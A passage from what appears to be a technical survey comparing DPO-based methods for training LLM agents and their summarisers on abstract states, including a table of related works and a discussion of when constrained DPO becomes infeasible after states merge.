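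DPO almost eliminated loops but recovered little of the success lost to summarising. With the larger Qwen3-32B, success rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. The preferred action in each pair came from later in the run, so it may not suit the earlier point at which training presents it. The same model writes the summaries, so training it to choose actions can also change its abstract states.

*COMPASS* (2025) applies DPO to the summariser instead. It generates four summaries for each task, runs the agent with each one, and scores each run as 1 for success minus 0.001 per token. Training reduced average token use from 2,847 to 1,993 with a similar success rate. Saving 1,000 tokens raises the score as much as completing the task, so training can trade success for fewer tokens, which a constraint on success would prevent.

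### Constrained DPO on learned abstract states

As of December 2026, no published method appears to train a policy with constrained DPO directly on learned abstract states, though existing work covers constrained DPO and learned abstract states separately.

| Work | What training changes | Method | Added condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | policy, which also writes the summaries | DPO | none |
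| *COMPASS* | summariser | DPO | penalty on tokens |
| *CoMem* | memory model | GRPO | limit on length |
| *Contrastive Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning* | abstraction, then policy | contrastive learning, then PPO | none |
| Chittepu and colleagues | abstraction | program search | minimum success rate |

Combining these parts would not be straightforward, because an abstraction that preserves a fixed agent's success may omit information that a better policy would need. In the merging example, an agent that always produces A performs just as well after the two situations merge, but DPO can no longer teach it to produce B in the second.

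Merging can also make a constraint impossible to meet. In the example, the data would contain the same abstract state with opposite labels, and no policy can satisfy both under the hard version of Constrained PO. C2-DPO's condition would remain feasible because it does not depend on which response the label favours. A policy could also meet a limit on average cost, but it could not avoid a response where it is harmful without also avoiding it where it is safe.
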